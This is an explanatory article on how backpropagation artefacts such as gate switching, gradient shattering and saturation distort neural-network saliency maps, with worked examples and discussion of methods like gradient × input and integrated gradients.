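# How backpropagation artefacts distort neural-network saliency maps

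## How a gradient becomes a saliency map

A saliency map colours each part of a neural network's input, usually a photograph, according to how strongly a chosen output responds to that part. People use these maps to check whether an image classifier reacts to a dog or to the grass behind it, and to find the words that push a text classifier towards one label. A saliency map is a kind of attribution, which is a set of scores, one per input feature, meant to reflect how much each feature contributed to one output. Most saliency maps are computed by backpropagation, which is also used to train the network. It works backwards from the output to the input, computing derivatives layer by layer.

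Saliency maps are often unreliable, even though the derivative is usually exact. A map can change abruptly between two photographs that look identical, stay dark over a feature the output depends on, show the grid of the network's pooling layers, or trace the outlines in the photograph regardless of the network's output. Such a pattern is an artefact when it comes from how people compute or read the gradient rather than from what the output depends on.

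### Classifiers, logits and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the input is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A neural network computes the scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function, very often the rectifier ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer outputs raw class scores called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to one.

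The gradient of a logit is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input number. An entry of 6 means that a very small increase in that number, with the others held fixed, raises the logit by about 6 times as much.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed using the gradient to measure each pixel's importance. They started from a linear classifier with score wᵀx + b, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the gradient at the image. So they took the absolute value of every entry in the gradient, kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and drew the result, which takes one backward pass to compute.

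*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* computes saliency maps by differentiating a class's logit rather than its probability. A probability can also rise because the scores of other classes fall, which is the reason the paper gives for using logits in a related technique that searches for the image with the highest class score. A saliency map of the probability would have the same problem. The gradient of a class's probability P is P times the difference between that class's logit gradient and the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients, so the map would partly show what lowers the other classes' scores.

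Turning a gradient into an image also involves choices, so the same gradient can produce visibly different maps. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, which makes evidence for the class look the same as evidence against it. For this reason, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left this kind of map out of their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value across the channels, while others add the channels' absolute values together.

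Still, saliency maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues entered theirs in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, using colour segmentation to expand the brightest pixels into an object outline. With five guesses allowed per image, their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The winner had trained for localisation, while their network had learned only from class labels. This is decent evidence that large gradients tend to fall on the object, but weaker evidence that the bright pixels are the ones that determined the score.

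### The backward pass as a product of matrices

To see how a map can go wrong, one has to follow the derivative through the layers. Take a network with three hidden layers. The first computes a₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), the next a₂ = ReLU(W₂a₁ + b₂), the last a₃ = ReLU(W₃a₂ + b₃), and the logit is f = wᵀa₃ + c. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 where its input was positive and 0 where its input was negative. (At exactly zero the derivative does not exist, and software picks a value, usually 0.) In the backward pass each unit therefore acts as a gate: an open gate lets the incoming derivative through unchanged, and a shut gate replaces it with zero. Collect the gates of each layer in a diagonal matrix M, with a 1 for every open gate and a 0 for every shut one. The chain rule then gives

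∇f(x) = W₁ᵀ M₁ W₂ᵀ M₂ W₃ᵀ M₃ w,

which is, but for notation, the form that Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, use in their analysis of backward rules. It runs from right to left. Start with the output weights w, delete the entries whose units were off, multiply by the transposed weights of the layer below, delete again, and carry on down to the pixels. Convolutional layers fit the same scheme, because a convolution is a matrix multiplication with many repeated weights.

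The input x and the biases do not appear in the product and affect the gradient only through the gates. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear. Its gradient stays constant as long as no gate switches and changes abruptly when one does.

Ancona and colleagues describe the same quantity as a sum over all paths from a pixel to the logit. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it if every gate on it is open, and zero if any gate is shut.

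### A network with two hidden units

A network small enough to work by hand shows all of this. It has two inputs, two hidden units and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂), f = 3h₁ − h₂.

At the input (1, 1.5) both units receive 0.5, so both gates are open and f = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ is the sum of 2 × 3 = 6 through h₁ and (−1) × (−1) = 1 through h₂, which is 7. For x₂ the two routes contribute −3 and −1, which sum to −4. At (2, 1) the second unit receives −1, so its gate is closed and only the routes through h₁ contribute, giving a gradient of (6, −3). At (1, 3) the first gate is closed instead, and the gradient is (1, −1).

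| Input (x₁, x₂) | Open gates | f | Gradient | Gradient × input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | h₁ | 9 | (6, −3) | (12, −3) | 9 |
| (1, 1.5) | h₁ and h₂ | 1 | (7, −4) | (7, −6) | 1 |
| (1, 3) | h₂ | −2 | (1, −1) | (1, −3) | −2 |

If x₁ stays at 1 and x₂ moves from 1.99 to 2.01, the output changes only from −0.96 to −1.01. But the gate of h₁ shuts at x₂ = 2, and the gradient jumps from (7, −4) to (1, −1). On a saliency map, x₁ would drop to a seventh of its brightness. Much of the software rescales each map to its own brightest pixel, in which case x₁ would stay at full brightness and x₂ would rise from just over half brightness to full. Both gradients are correct, and they differ because the function's slope changes abruptly at x₂ = 2.

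### Gradient × input and completeness

The fifth column of the table contains each derivative multiplied by the value of its feature. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) suggested this product in *Not Just A Black Box* because it made image maps much sharper. They interpreted it as a first-order estimate of how much setting the feature to zero would reduce the output.

In the two-unit network, the products add up to f at all three inputs because the network has no biases. Without biases, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies what every unit receives by the same number, so no gate switches and the output is multiplied by that number too. Along the line from the origin to x, the output is therefore a straight line through zero. Its height at x is the slope times the distance, which equals the sum of each derivative times its feature. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) state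 this for every ReLU network without biases in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. Completeness is the property that attributions add up to the output, or to its change from a baseline such as a black image. Gradient × input has this property in the two-unit network even though the network is not linear, so Sarpong and Commey (2026) are too strict when they write, in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that it holds only for linear models.

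In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved that in such networks gradient × input equals integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, which normally takes about 20 to 300 gradient computations, while gradient × input takes one. They built such a network by removing the bias from every layer, and found the loss of accuracy surprisingly small.

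Most networks do have biases, which can make the sum of the products smaller or larger than the output. If the first unit has a bias of 1, so that h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1), the output at (2, 1) rises to 12, but the gradient stays at (6, −3) and the products still add up to 9. The missing 3 is the bias multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding this term for every bias in the network always makes the sum equal the output. They also count constants in other layers as biases, such as the running averages of batch normalisation (a layer that rescales its inputs by stored statistics), and report that in practical networks these are often much larger than the explicit biases. Gradient × input may therefore leave out a substantial part of the output.

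The individual shares can be wrong even when their total is exact. At the input (1, 3), the share of x₂ is −3, so by the first-order estimate, setting x₂ to zero should raise the output by 3, from −2 to 1. The output actually rises by 8, to f(1, 0) = 6. The gate of h₁ is closed at (1, 3) but opens on the way to (1, 0), and no derivative taken at (1, 3) can reflect that change.

Because the method multiplies the gradient map by the photograph, a feature whose value is zero gets a score of zero, however large its derivative. These features are black pixels if the values run from 0 to 1, or average grey pixels if the software first subtracts the mean. The multiplication must also carry some of the photograph's sharp edges into the map. Ancona and colleagues remark that nobody had settled how much of the improvement in sharpness came from the original image.

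### Where the distortions come from

It helps to keep apart three sources of trouble, because a cure for one may do nothing for another.

A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, which can differ from how much that input contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments. Suppose someone puts x₁ = $100,000 into one and x₂ = $1,000 into the other, and that together they will be worth C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ in ten years. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. However, $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from the first. Ranking the investments by derivative therefore gives the reverse of ranking them by contribution, though both rankings are correct. Ancona and colleagues call attributions based on the derivative local and those based on contribution global, and hold that an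 explanation usually needs the global kind.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, in general, no saliency map can meet both a local and a global requirement. The local requirement is that the map should not change within a region where the network is linear. The global requirement is that one can recover the output from the map and the input. A linear function of D features has D weights and one constant, but a map holds only D numbers. Networks without biases are an exception because the constant is zero. Methods that enforce completeness can produce odd results. In one of their examples, the output near three different inputs is 3x₁ + x₂, so x₁ has three times the effect of x₂ at each of them. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives (10, 6) at the input (4, 4), but (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), so the two features tie at the second input and x₂ ranks higher at the third.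 This happens because the path from the baseline crosses a region with different slopes, and that region makes up a larger share of the path when the path beyond it is shorter.

Two well-known criticisms of gradient maps apply even when the derivative is exact. One is saturation, where the output has gone flat and the gradient vanishes even though the feature was needed to reach that output. The other is gradient shattering, where the gradients at different inputs lose their correlation as the network gets deeper.

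The architecture can also leave an imprint on the map. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest value in each window, so in the backward pass, as Simonyan and colleagues set out, the whole derivative goes to the position that held that value. If the values in a window are 5, 4.9, 1 and 0, the position holding 5 gets all of the derivative and the one holding 4.9 gets none. Strided convolutions, which move their filter several pixels at a time, have a similar effect because some pixels lie under more filter positions than others and so collect more terms in the sum over routes. The resulting texture follows the layout of the layers and can appear even in the map of an untrained network.

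Lastly, some methods change the backpropagation rule at certain layers, so the backward pass may not compute a derivative at all. The simplest case is the DeconvNet, an early method for projecting a unit's activity back onto the image. Simonyan and colleagues showed that it differs from the gradient only at the ReLUs, where it blocks negative backward signals and lets positive ones through, whether or not the unit was on. In the two-unit network, the signals arriving at h₁ and h₂ are the output weights, 3 and −1. The DeconvNet rule keeps the 3, drops the −1, and returns (6, −3). It returns the same result at (2, 1), where this is the gradient, and at (1, 1.5) and (1, 3), where it is not. When the backward pass contains only ReLUs and fixed weights, the result cannot depend on the input. Averaging over many slightly altered inputs, a common remedy for gradients that change abruptly, would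 therefore still give (6, −3).

One substitute rule, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output score back through the layers, and each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the basic form of LRP reduces to gradient × input in a ReLU network. Ancona and colleagues explain that LRP replaces the slope of the non-linear function with the ratio of its output to its input, and for a ReLU both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For a sigmoid, the ratio and the slope differ. A sigmoid returns 0.5 for an input of 0, so the ratio becomes very large for inputs near 0, and the scores concentrate on a few features.

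### The tests

It is hard to tell whether a saliency map is wrong, because nobody has the true attribution to compare it with. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* applies three methods to three pictures, using VGG-16, a standard image network. One picture shows a dog beside a book, which the network labels a greyhound with 35% probability. The plain gradient highlights the dog and, oddly, some areas around the book. Grad-CAM, a method that stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, highlights only the book. Perhaps the network did use the book, absurd as that looks. Researchers have devised indirect tests of saliency maps, but they disagree about how far to trust the scores.

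Deletion and insertion are faithfulness metrics, which score how well an attribution predicts how removing or restoring features changes the output. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced them in their current form in *RISE* (2018). Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of importance, highest first, and plots the class probability as it falls. A smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better because the probability should rise quickly. According to *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), the original work filled deleted pixels with a plain default value and began insertion from a blurred copy of the image. In one of its examples, covering about 4% of the pixels was enough to change the classification.

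Localisation metrics score how much of an attribution falls on the labelled object. One of them, the pointing game, counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. A grid version tiles several images of different classes into one input and measures the share of positive attribution that falls in the tile of the class being explained.

Stability is the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by at most a small distance r. With r = 0.02, the stability of the two-unit network's plain gradient is 0 at (2, 1), where no gate is close to switching, and about 6.7 at (1, 1.99).

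Completeness error is the difference between the sum of the attributions and the network's output, or the output's change from the baseline if the method uses one. In the example with a bias of 1, the error was 3 out of 12. Methods designed to be complete pass this test automatically, so it can only distinguish among the others.

The parameter-randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the trained weights with random ones, often layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the maps before and after. Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that ignores the last layer cannot explain the prediction faithfully, because the last layer is where the network makes it. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, since, as Sarpong and Commey note, a map can change along with the weights and still be of no use to its reader.

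## Gradient shattering in deep networks

The gradient of the two-unit network jumps along only two lines, one for each gate. A deep network has thousands of gates, and whether each opens depends on the layers beneath it, so a small change in the input can switch many at once. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) found that in an untrained rectifier network without skip connections, the correlation between the gradients at two inputs falls exponentially with depth.

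Residual networks contain skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Very deep residual networks learn much better than plain feedforward ones, even when careful initial weights and batch normalisation keep the gradient from vanishing or exploding during backpropagation. Balduzzi and colleagues, who were studying training rather than saliency maps, wanted to know what other problem the skip connections solve.

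### A network with a single input

"The Shattered Gradients Problem" uses a network that takes one number and returns one number, so that its gradient is easy to plot. Each hidden layer has 200 rectifier units, and the weights are random and untrained. The derivative of the output is computed at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. If every unit were linear, the plot of these derivatives would be a horizontal line.

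With one hidden layer, the plot of the derivative against the input x looks like brown noise, in which each value is the previous one plus a small random step. Every hidden unit in this network receives x minus its own bias, so as x increases the units switch on one after another, and each adds its output weight to the derivative. The derivative is therefore a running sum of random weights, or a random walk. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that it converges to Brownian motion as the layer gets wider. Neighbouring inputs activate nearly all the same units, so they have nearly the same slope.

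With 24 layers, the plot of gradients looks like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before, even though neighbouring inputs on the grid are only about 0.016 apart. On a fine enough grid, the plot would show steps, because a ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces. The gradients of a 50-layer residual network also lose structure with depth, but some correlation between neighbours survives.

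### Counting shared paths

The proof uses the previous section's sum over paths, in which each path whose gates are all open contributes the product of its weights. Suppose the network has L layers of N units, and its weights are independent and random with mean zero and variance 2/N, a common choice that keeps gradient size steady from layer to layer. The covariance between the gradients at two inputs is then a sum over pairs of paths. Two different paths differ in at least one weight, so the product of their contributions averages to zero, and only a path paired with itself adds to the covariance. The covariance is therefore the number of paths open at both inputs multiplied by (2/N)ᴸ, the variance of a single path's contribution.

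To count the paths, Balduzzi and colleagues assume that all pairs of inputs are "typical datapoints": in every layer, half the units are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, as if a separate coin flip had set each gate for each input. Then (N/2)ᴸ paths are open at one input, and the variance of the gradient is

(N/2)ᴸ × (2/N)ᴸ = 1.

The number of paths open at both inputs is (N/4)ᴸ, which gives a covariance of

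(N/4)ᴸ × (2/N)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ.

Because the variance is 1, this covariance is also the correlation. Each extra layer halves the fraction of paths open for one input that are also open for the other.

In a residual network, a path can also skip a layer. The skip connection is open for both inputs, so at each layer it contributes 1 to the variance and 1 to the covariance, while the route through the units contributes 1 and ½. After L layers, the gradient variance is 2ᴸ, the covariance is (3/2)ᴸ and the correlation is (3/4)ᴸ. Skip connections alone slow the decay in correlation, but the decay is still exponential, and the gradient variance grows exponentially.

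Batch normalisation has a much larger effect. Each layer of a residual network adds its output to the signal, so the signal's variance grows in proportion to depth. Normalising each layer's input scales it back down, so a late layer adds only a small fraction to the accumulated signal. Multiplying each layer's contribution by a constant β below 1, which others had done to stabilise training, shrinks that fraction further. The correlation then falls roughly as 1/(β√L). This formula is an approximation for large β²L. At 100 layers and β = 0.1, it gives a correlation of 1, whereas the exact product in the proof gives 0.7.

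| Untrained network | Correlation at 10 layers | Correlation at 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.001 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Residual, no normalisation | 0.056 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.7 |

Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a variant in which the correlation does not vanish with depth. If each of the network's L layers contributes only 1/L to the variance, the correlation tends to 1/√e, about 0.61, as L grows, although each layer then contributes less.

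### How far the assumption reaches

The formula depends mainly on the coin-flip assumption, which Balduzzi and colleagues checked by recording which units were on for which inputs. With batch normalisation, the assumption holds on average. Without it, the share of units that are on for both inputs in a pair rises with depth, and by layer 50 most units are either on for every input or off for every input. A unit that is always on is in effect linear, and one that is always off contributes nothing. A plain feedforward network without normalisation should therefore shatter less than the formula predicts. Normalisation makes each unit respond to about half the inputs, which uses the rectifiers more efficiently but makes the pattern of active units vary more from one input to the next.

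The assumption also fails for pairs of photographs that look the same, which are the inputs that matter most to someone reading a saliency map. Suppose half the units in each layer are on for each photograph, and a share c, close to one half, are on for both. The same count gives a gradient correlation of (2c)ᴸ. If c is 0.49, the correlation is 0.82 at 10 layers, 0.36 at 50 and 0.13 at 100. It still falls exponentially with depth, but far more slowly than 1/2ᴸ.

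The proof also makes a subtler simplification by treating the pattern of open gates as given while it averages over the weights, although the weights determine which gates open. Balduzzi and colleagues say that their exact quantities depend on the set-up and that only the broad behaviour should carry over to other set-ups.

They did find that behaviour with real images. They took 256 pictures at a time from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and computed the gradients in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers, all with batch normalisation. In the two-layer networks, groups of pictures have visibly similar gradients. These groups disappear quickly as depth increases in the feedforward network, but are still visible at 50 layers in the residual network with β = 0.1. The paper doesn't describe training these networks, and its conclusion is about randomly initialised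 ones.

### The "looks linear" initialisation

Shattering requires gates that differ between inputs, so a linear network cannot shatter at any depth. Balduzzi and colleagues used this to design a network that starts out linear and becomes non-linear only as it learns. Each unit passes on two numbers, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), and the next layer begins with mirrored weights, W for the first and −W for the second. Its input is then

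W·ReLU(z) − W·ReLU(−z) = Wz.

If z is −3, for instance, the first term is zero and the second is −3W, which is what a linear unit would output. The gradient is therefore identical at every input at the start of training. Once the two blocks of weights stop mirroring each other, the network is no longer linear and its gradient can vary from input to input.

Balduzzi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at depths of up to 198 layers, with ten networks for each setting. Ordinary ReLU networks got steadily worse with depth, and at 198 layers they fell below the 40% accuracy of a linear classifier. Networks with the "looks linear" initialization performed about as well as residual networks. This is good evidence that something about the initial gradients makes deep networks hard to train, but it does not show that shattering is the cause, because the "looks linear" networks also began with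 orthogonal weight matrices and the other networks did not.

The method guarantees little about saliency maps, which are used to explain trained networks. It makes gradients agree before training but does not limit how far they diverge afterwards.

### From different inputs to neighbouring pixels

The theorem compares gradients at different inputs, whereas the speckle in a saliency map is variation between pixels in the gradient at one input. The scalar network, for example, takes a single number as input, so its saliency map would be a single pixel and could not be speckled.

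The path count can also be applied to neighbouring pixels. In a fully connected network, a path that starts at one pixel never coincides with a path that starts at another, so the derivatives at the two pixels have zero covariance at any depth, even if linear units replace all the rectifiers. The map of an untrained fully connected network is therefore pure speckle from the first layer on, and adding layers cannot make it more so. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account, in which depth causes the speckle. In a convolutional network, neighbouring pixels share filter weights, which complicates the count, and Balduzzi and colleagues did not attempt it.

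Gradient shattering should make saliency maps unstable from one input to another. If the gradients at two inputs are uncorrelated, their maps are too, whether each map is speckled or smooth.

The proof also may not apply to trained networks. It assumes independent weights with mean zero, but training adjusts all the weights together to fit the same data. Different path weights may then be correlated, in which case counting shared paths no longer gives the covariance. Balduzzi and colleagues write that shattering should decrease during training, but they do not say by how much.

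### Measurements on trained networks

There is evidence that the gradients of trained networks are unstable. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which proposed averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, plots a trained classifier's partial derivatives along a short line between images that look identical. The derivatives fluctuate strongly, even though the classifier labels the images correctly all along the line. Shattering would produce this kind of behaviour, but a plot for one network cannot show whether depth is responsible.

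Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, come closest to testing the popular claim that shattering causes speckle in saliency maps, because they measured the graininess of individual maps and varied the depth of trained networks. Their score, the expected frequency, is higher when brightness changes more sharply between nearby pixels. Depth made little difference to the spectrum of the maps, skip connections altered it slightly, and batch normalisation made the maps considerably grainier. If the shattering theorem applied to speckle, deeper networks should have given noisier maps and skip connections should have helped a good deal. Mehrpanah and colleagues note the tension with earlier work but do not resolve it.

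The findings may not contradict each other, since the two groups measured different things. The result for batch normalisation even fits the observation that normalisation scatters the gates of a feedforward network. But the main experiments used networks of only three to five layers, with slightly deeper ones for the skip connections, so they provide little evidence about networks with, say, 50 or 100 layers.

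The same experiments do suggest that ReLU contributes to the grain in gradient maps. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the network with a smooth approximation of ReLU instead, the expected frequency of the plain gradient map fell from 0.390 to 0.202 on their scale. They argue that the sharp corners of ReLU let a network depend on abrupt changes in the image, which produces the grain. Their supporting theorem assumes that neighbouring features are strongly correlated, as pixels are, and approximates neural networks with kernel methods, a step they advise treating with caution. The result did not carry over to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The expected frequency there was 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU, a smoother activation function, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts.

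None of this measures the quantity in the theorem. A direct test would compute the correlation between gradients at pairs of inputs, before and after training, in networks of different depths. Balduzzi and colleagues analyse networks only at initialisation, and Mehrpanah and colleagues compare pixels within a map. Neither paper shows how much of the shattering survives training, in old networks or modern ones.

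### How shattering became the standard explanation

Papers on attribution have nevertheless come to treat the matter as settled. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues wrote in *NoiseGrad* (2022) that gradient-based methods tend to suffer from shattering, which often makes their maps noisy, but conceded that nobody understood well why averaging over noisy inputs improves a map. Later papers have mostly dropped such reservations. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites earlier work as having quantified how gradient noise grows with depth. In *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (2025), Hill, McKee and colleagues call shattering a "well-known" problem that SmoothGrad was meant to relieve. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) states that gradients approach white noise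 as depth grows, but omits the condition that the network is untrained.

Gradient shattering cannot explain unstable Grad-CAM maps in a standard residual network. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, and only an averaging step and a linear layer lie above it, so the gradient of a logit there is the same for every input. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless states that Grad-CAM and its relatives are susceptible to shattering, which can make their maps unstable.

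A minority of papers leave open whether gradient shattering explains the noise in saliency maps. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists discontinuous gradients as one of three hypotheses, along with saturation and the possibility that the scattered pixels matter to the network, then defends a different explanation of its own. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) recommends smoothing but acknowledges that the noise might encode real features of the trained model.

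Someone who attributes speckle to gradient shattering will feel free to average it away, and may remove accurate information about what the network responds to. They may also choose a shallower network, or one with skip connections, to get cleaner maps, but the measurements by Mehrpanah and colleagues give little reason to expect that this will work.

### What an unstable map suggests to its reader

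An unstable saliency map can mislead because it may shift even when the model's accuracy barely changes. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) studied a network trained to forecast the weather over France on a grid with points about 2.5 km apart. They mapped which parts of the high-altitude wind field influenced the predicted rainfall around Paris, then added random noise to the wind and recomputed the map. For noise with a standard deviation below 0.4 of the wind's range, the forecast error rose by less than 1%, but the centre of the attribution moved by 10 to 15 km on average. The brightest point moved by about 32 km at the higher noise levels. When the model ran for five steps, feeding each forecast into the next, the brightest point moved by up to 115 km, while the error stayed within 1.5% of its original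 value.

Essafouri and colleagues repeat the standard account that shattering makes gradients noisy, but they attribute this displacement to the network's pooling and attention layers instead. Their experiment also differs from the case of two indistinguishable photographs, because noise of that size changes the wind field a great deal. The forecast may have held steady partly because wind is only one of the model's 21 input channels.

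Each map gives the slope of the forecast at one wind field, and slopes can change completely while the output hardly changes, as they do in the two-unit network when x₂ passes 2. The difference between the two maps therefore doesn't show that the model stopped relying on the wind in one place and started relying on it in another, though a forecaster who compared them would probably conclude that. To find out whether the forecast depends on the wind at the highlighted spot, the forecaster would have to change the wind there by a realistic amount and run the model again.

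## Flat regions where the gradient vanishes

A gradient can also mislead by being too small where a function saturates, or levels off. For example, as x goes from 0 to 1, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) rises from 0 to 0.993, while its derivative, 5e^(−5x), falls from 5 to 0.034. The whole rise comes from x, but the gradient at x = 1 is close to zero, and multiplying it by the input still gives only 0.034.

A vanishing gradient becomes misleading when a saliency map compares features. Suppose the output is 1 − e^(−5x) + 0.1y. At x = y = 1, x contributes 0.993 and y contributes 0.1, but their derivatives are 0.034 and 0.1, so a saliency map would show y about three times as bright as x.

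The output of a ReLU network can be flat over a region of inputs, which makes the gradient there zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which reaches 1 at x = 1 and stays there, so its derivative at x = 2 is zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a two-input version, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1) both derivatives are zero, and setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, so a test that blanks out one feature at a time would also miss both. These examples depend on a bias, because a ReLU network without biases cannot level off along a straight line from the all-zero input.

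### Probabilities level off before logits

Saturation sets in sooner if the map shows the gradient of a probability. The formula given earlier for the gradient of a class's probability P can also take the form

∇P = P Σₖ Pₖ (∇z − ∇zₖ),

where z is the logit of the class and the sum runs over all the other classes. Their probabilities add up to 1 − P, so the gradient can be no larger than P(1 − P) times the largest difference between logit gradients. That factor is 0.25 when P is one half, 0.0099 when P is 0.99 and about 0.001 when P is 0.999. The logit may still be rising at its full rate.

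The weights Pₖ change how a map looks. When the network is nearly certain, the map mostly shows what separates the class from its few closest competitors. A factor common to all pixels would have no visible effect, because software usually rescales the brightness.

The ceiling on probabilities also makes scores hard to compare between inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a sigmoid output whose logit is x₁ + x₂, and measure contributions relative to x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the output is 0.5. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the output is almost 1 and x₁ gets a score of 0.5. If both are 100, the output is still almost 1, so each gets 0.25, although x₁ now adds twice as much to the logit. They therefore recommend scoring contributions to the logit instead. For softmax networks, they also suggest subtracting each feature's average contribution across the classes, since adding the same amount to every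 logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Saturation in trained networks

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for saturation in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. The network labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, and the largest gradients were still mostly outside the camera. They concluded that the areas were irrelevant to the classification.

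The conclusion is a little too strong, because the probability had itself saturated. The odds rose from about 159 to 1 to about 291 to 1, so the blacked-out areas had probably been counting against the label. The map was made from absolute values, so such evidence would also look bright. The example does show that the network didn't need those areas to recognise the camera.

In a broader test, Sundararajan and colleagues raised the brightness of thirty random ImageNet photographs from black to normal. The probability of the top class levelled off for every image, even where its final value was well below 1. For most images, this happened at about 20% of normal brightness. The logits and the activations of the inner layers levelled off too, so the softmax cannot be the only cause. They suspect that the gradients of important features shrink only after the network has learned those features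 well, when typical inputs are far from the decision boundary.

Some networks saturate more than others. In a language model built from LSTM units (an older design that reads one word at a time), the predicted probability was flat when the vectors representing ten input words were scaled to near full strength. In a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a biological target, only the last tenth of the scaling range was flat. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that a method designed to handle saturation did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that saturation rarely matters there. These models all date from 2017 or earlier, but *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, a much more recent paper, still found a plateau, on average, when fading in 100 ImageNet images.

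### Integrated gradients

If the gradient at the input is too small, one can add up the gradients on the way there. Choose a baseline x′, such as a black image, and move from it to the input x in a straight line, so that after a fraction α of the journey the point is x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule, the output F changes along the line at the rate

dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∂F/∂xᵢ,

with the derivatives taken at the current point. Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. The left side becomes F(x) − F(x′), and each term on the right becomes

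IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

which is the integrated-gradients score of feature i. The scores therefore add up to the change in the output, which is completeness. The jumps in a ReLU network's gradient do no harm as long as the path crosses them at isolated points.

For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) with a baseline of 0, the score at x = 1 is the integral of 5e^(−5α) from 0 to 1, or 0.993. A computer approximates the integral with a sum. With five steps and the gradient taken at the middle of each, the gradients are 3.033, 1.116, 0.410, 0.151 and 0.056. They average 0.953, which is about 4% too low. The formula in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* takes the gradient at the end of each step instead, which gives only 0.578 with five steps because the gradient falls so fast. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding steps if the scores do not approximately add up to the change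 in the output. A translation network they tested needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

Attributions can add up to the correct total without being divided sensibly among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which change from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, x₁ is always the smaller input, so it gets credit for the whole change of 1. Raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, because the output stays at 0 until x₂ moves. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over all such orders, gives each input half. All three divisions satisfy completeness, since each sums to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally when they have equal values, but they acknowledge that preferring its answer to the Shapley value's is somewhat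 subjective.

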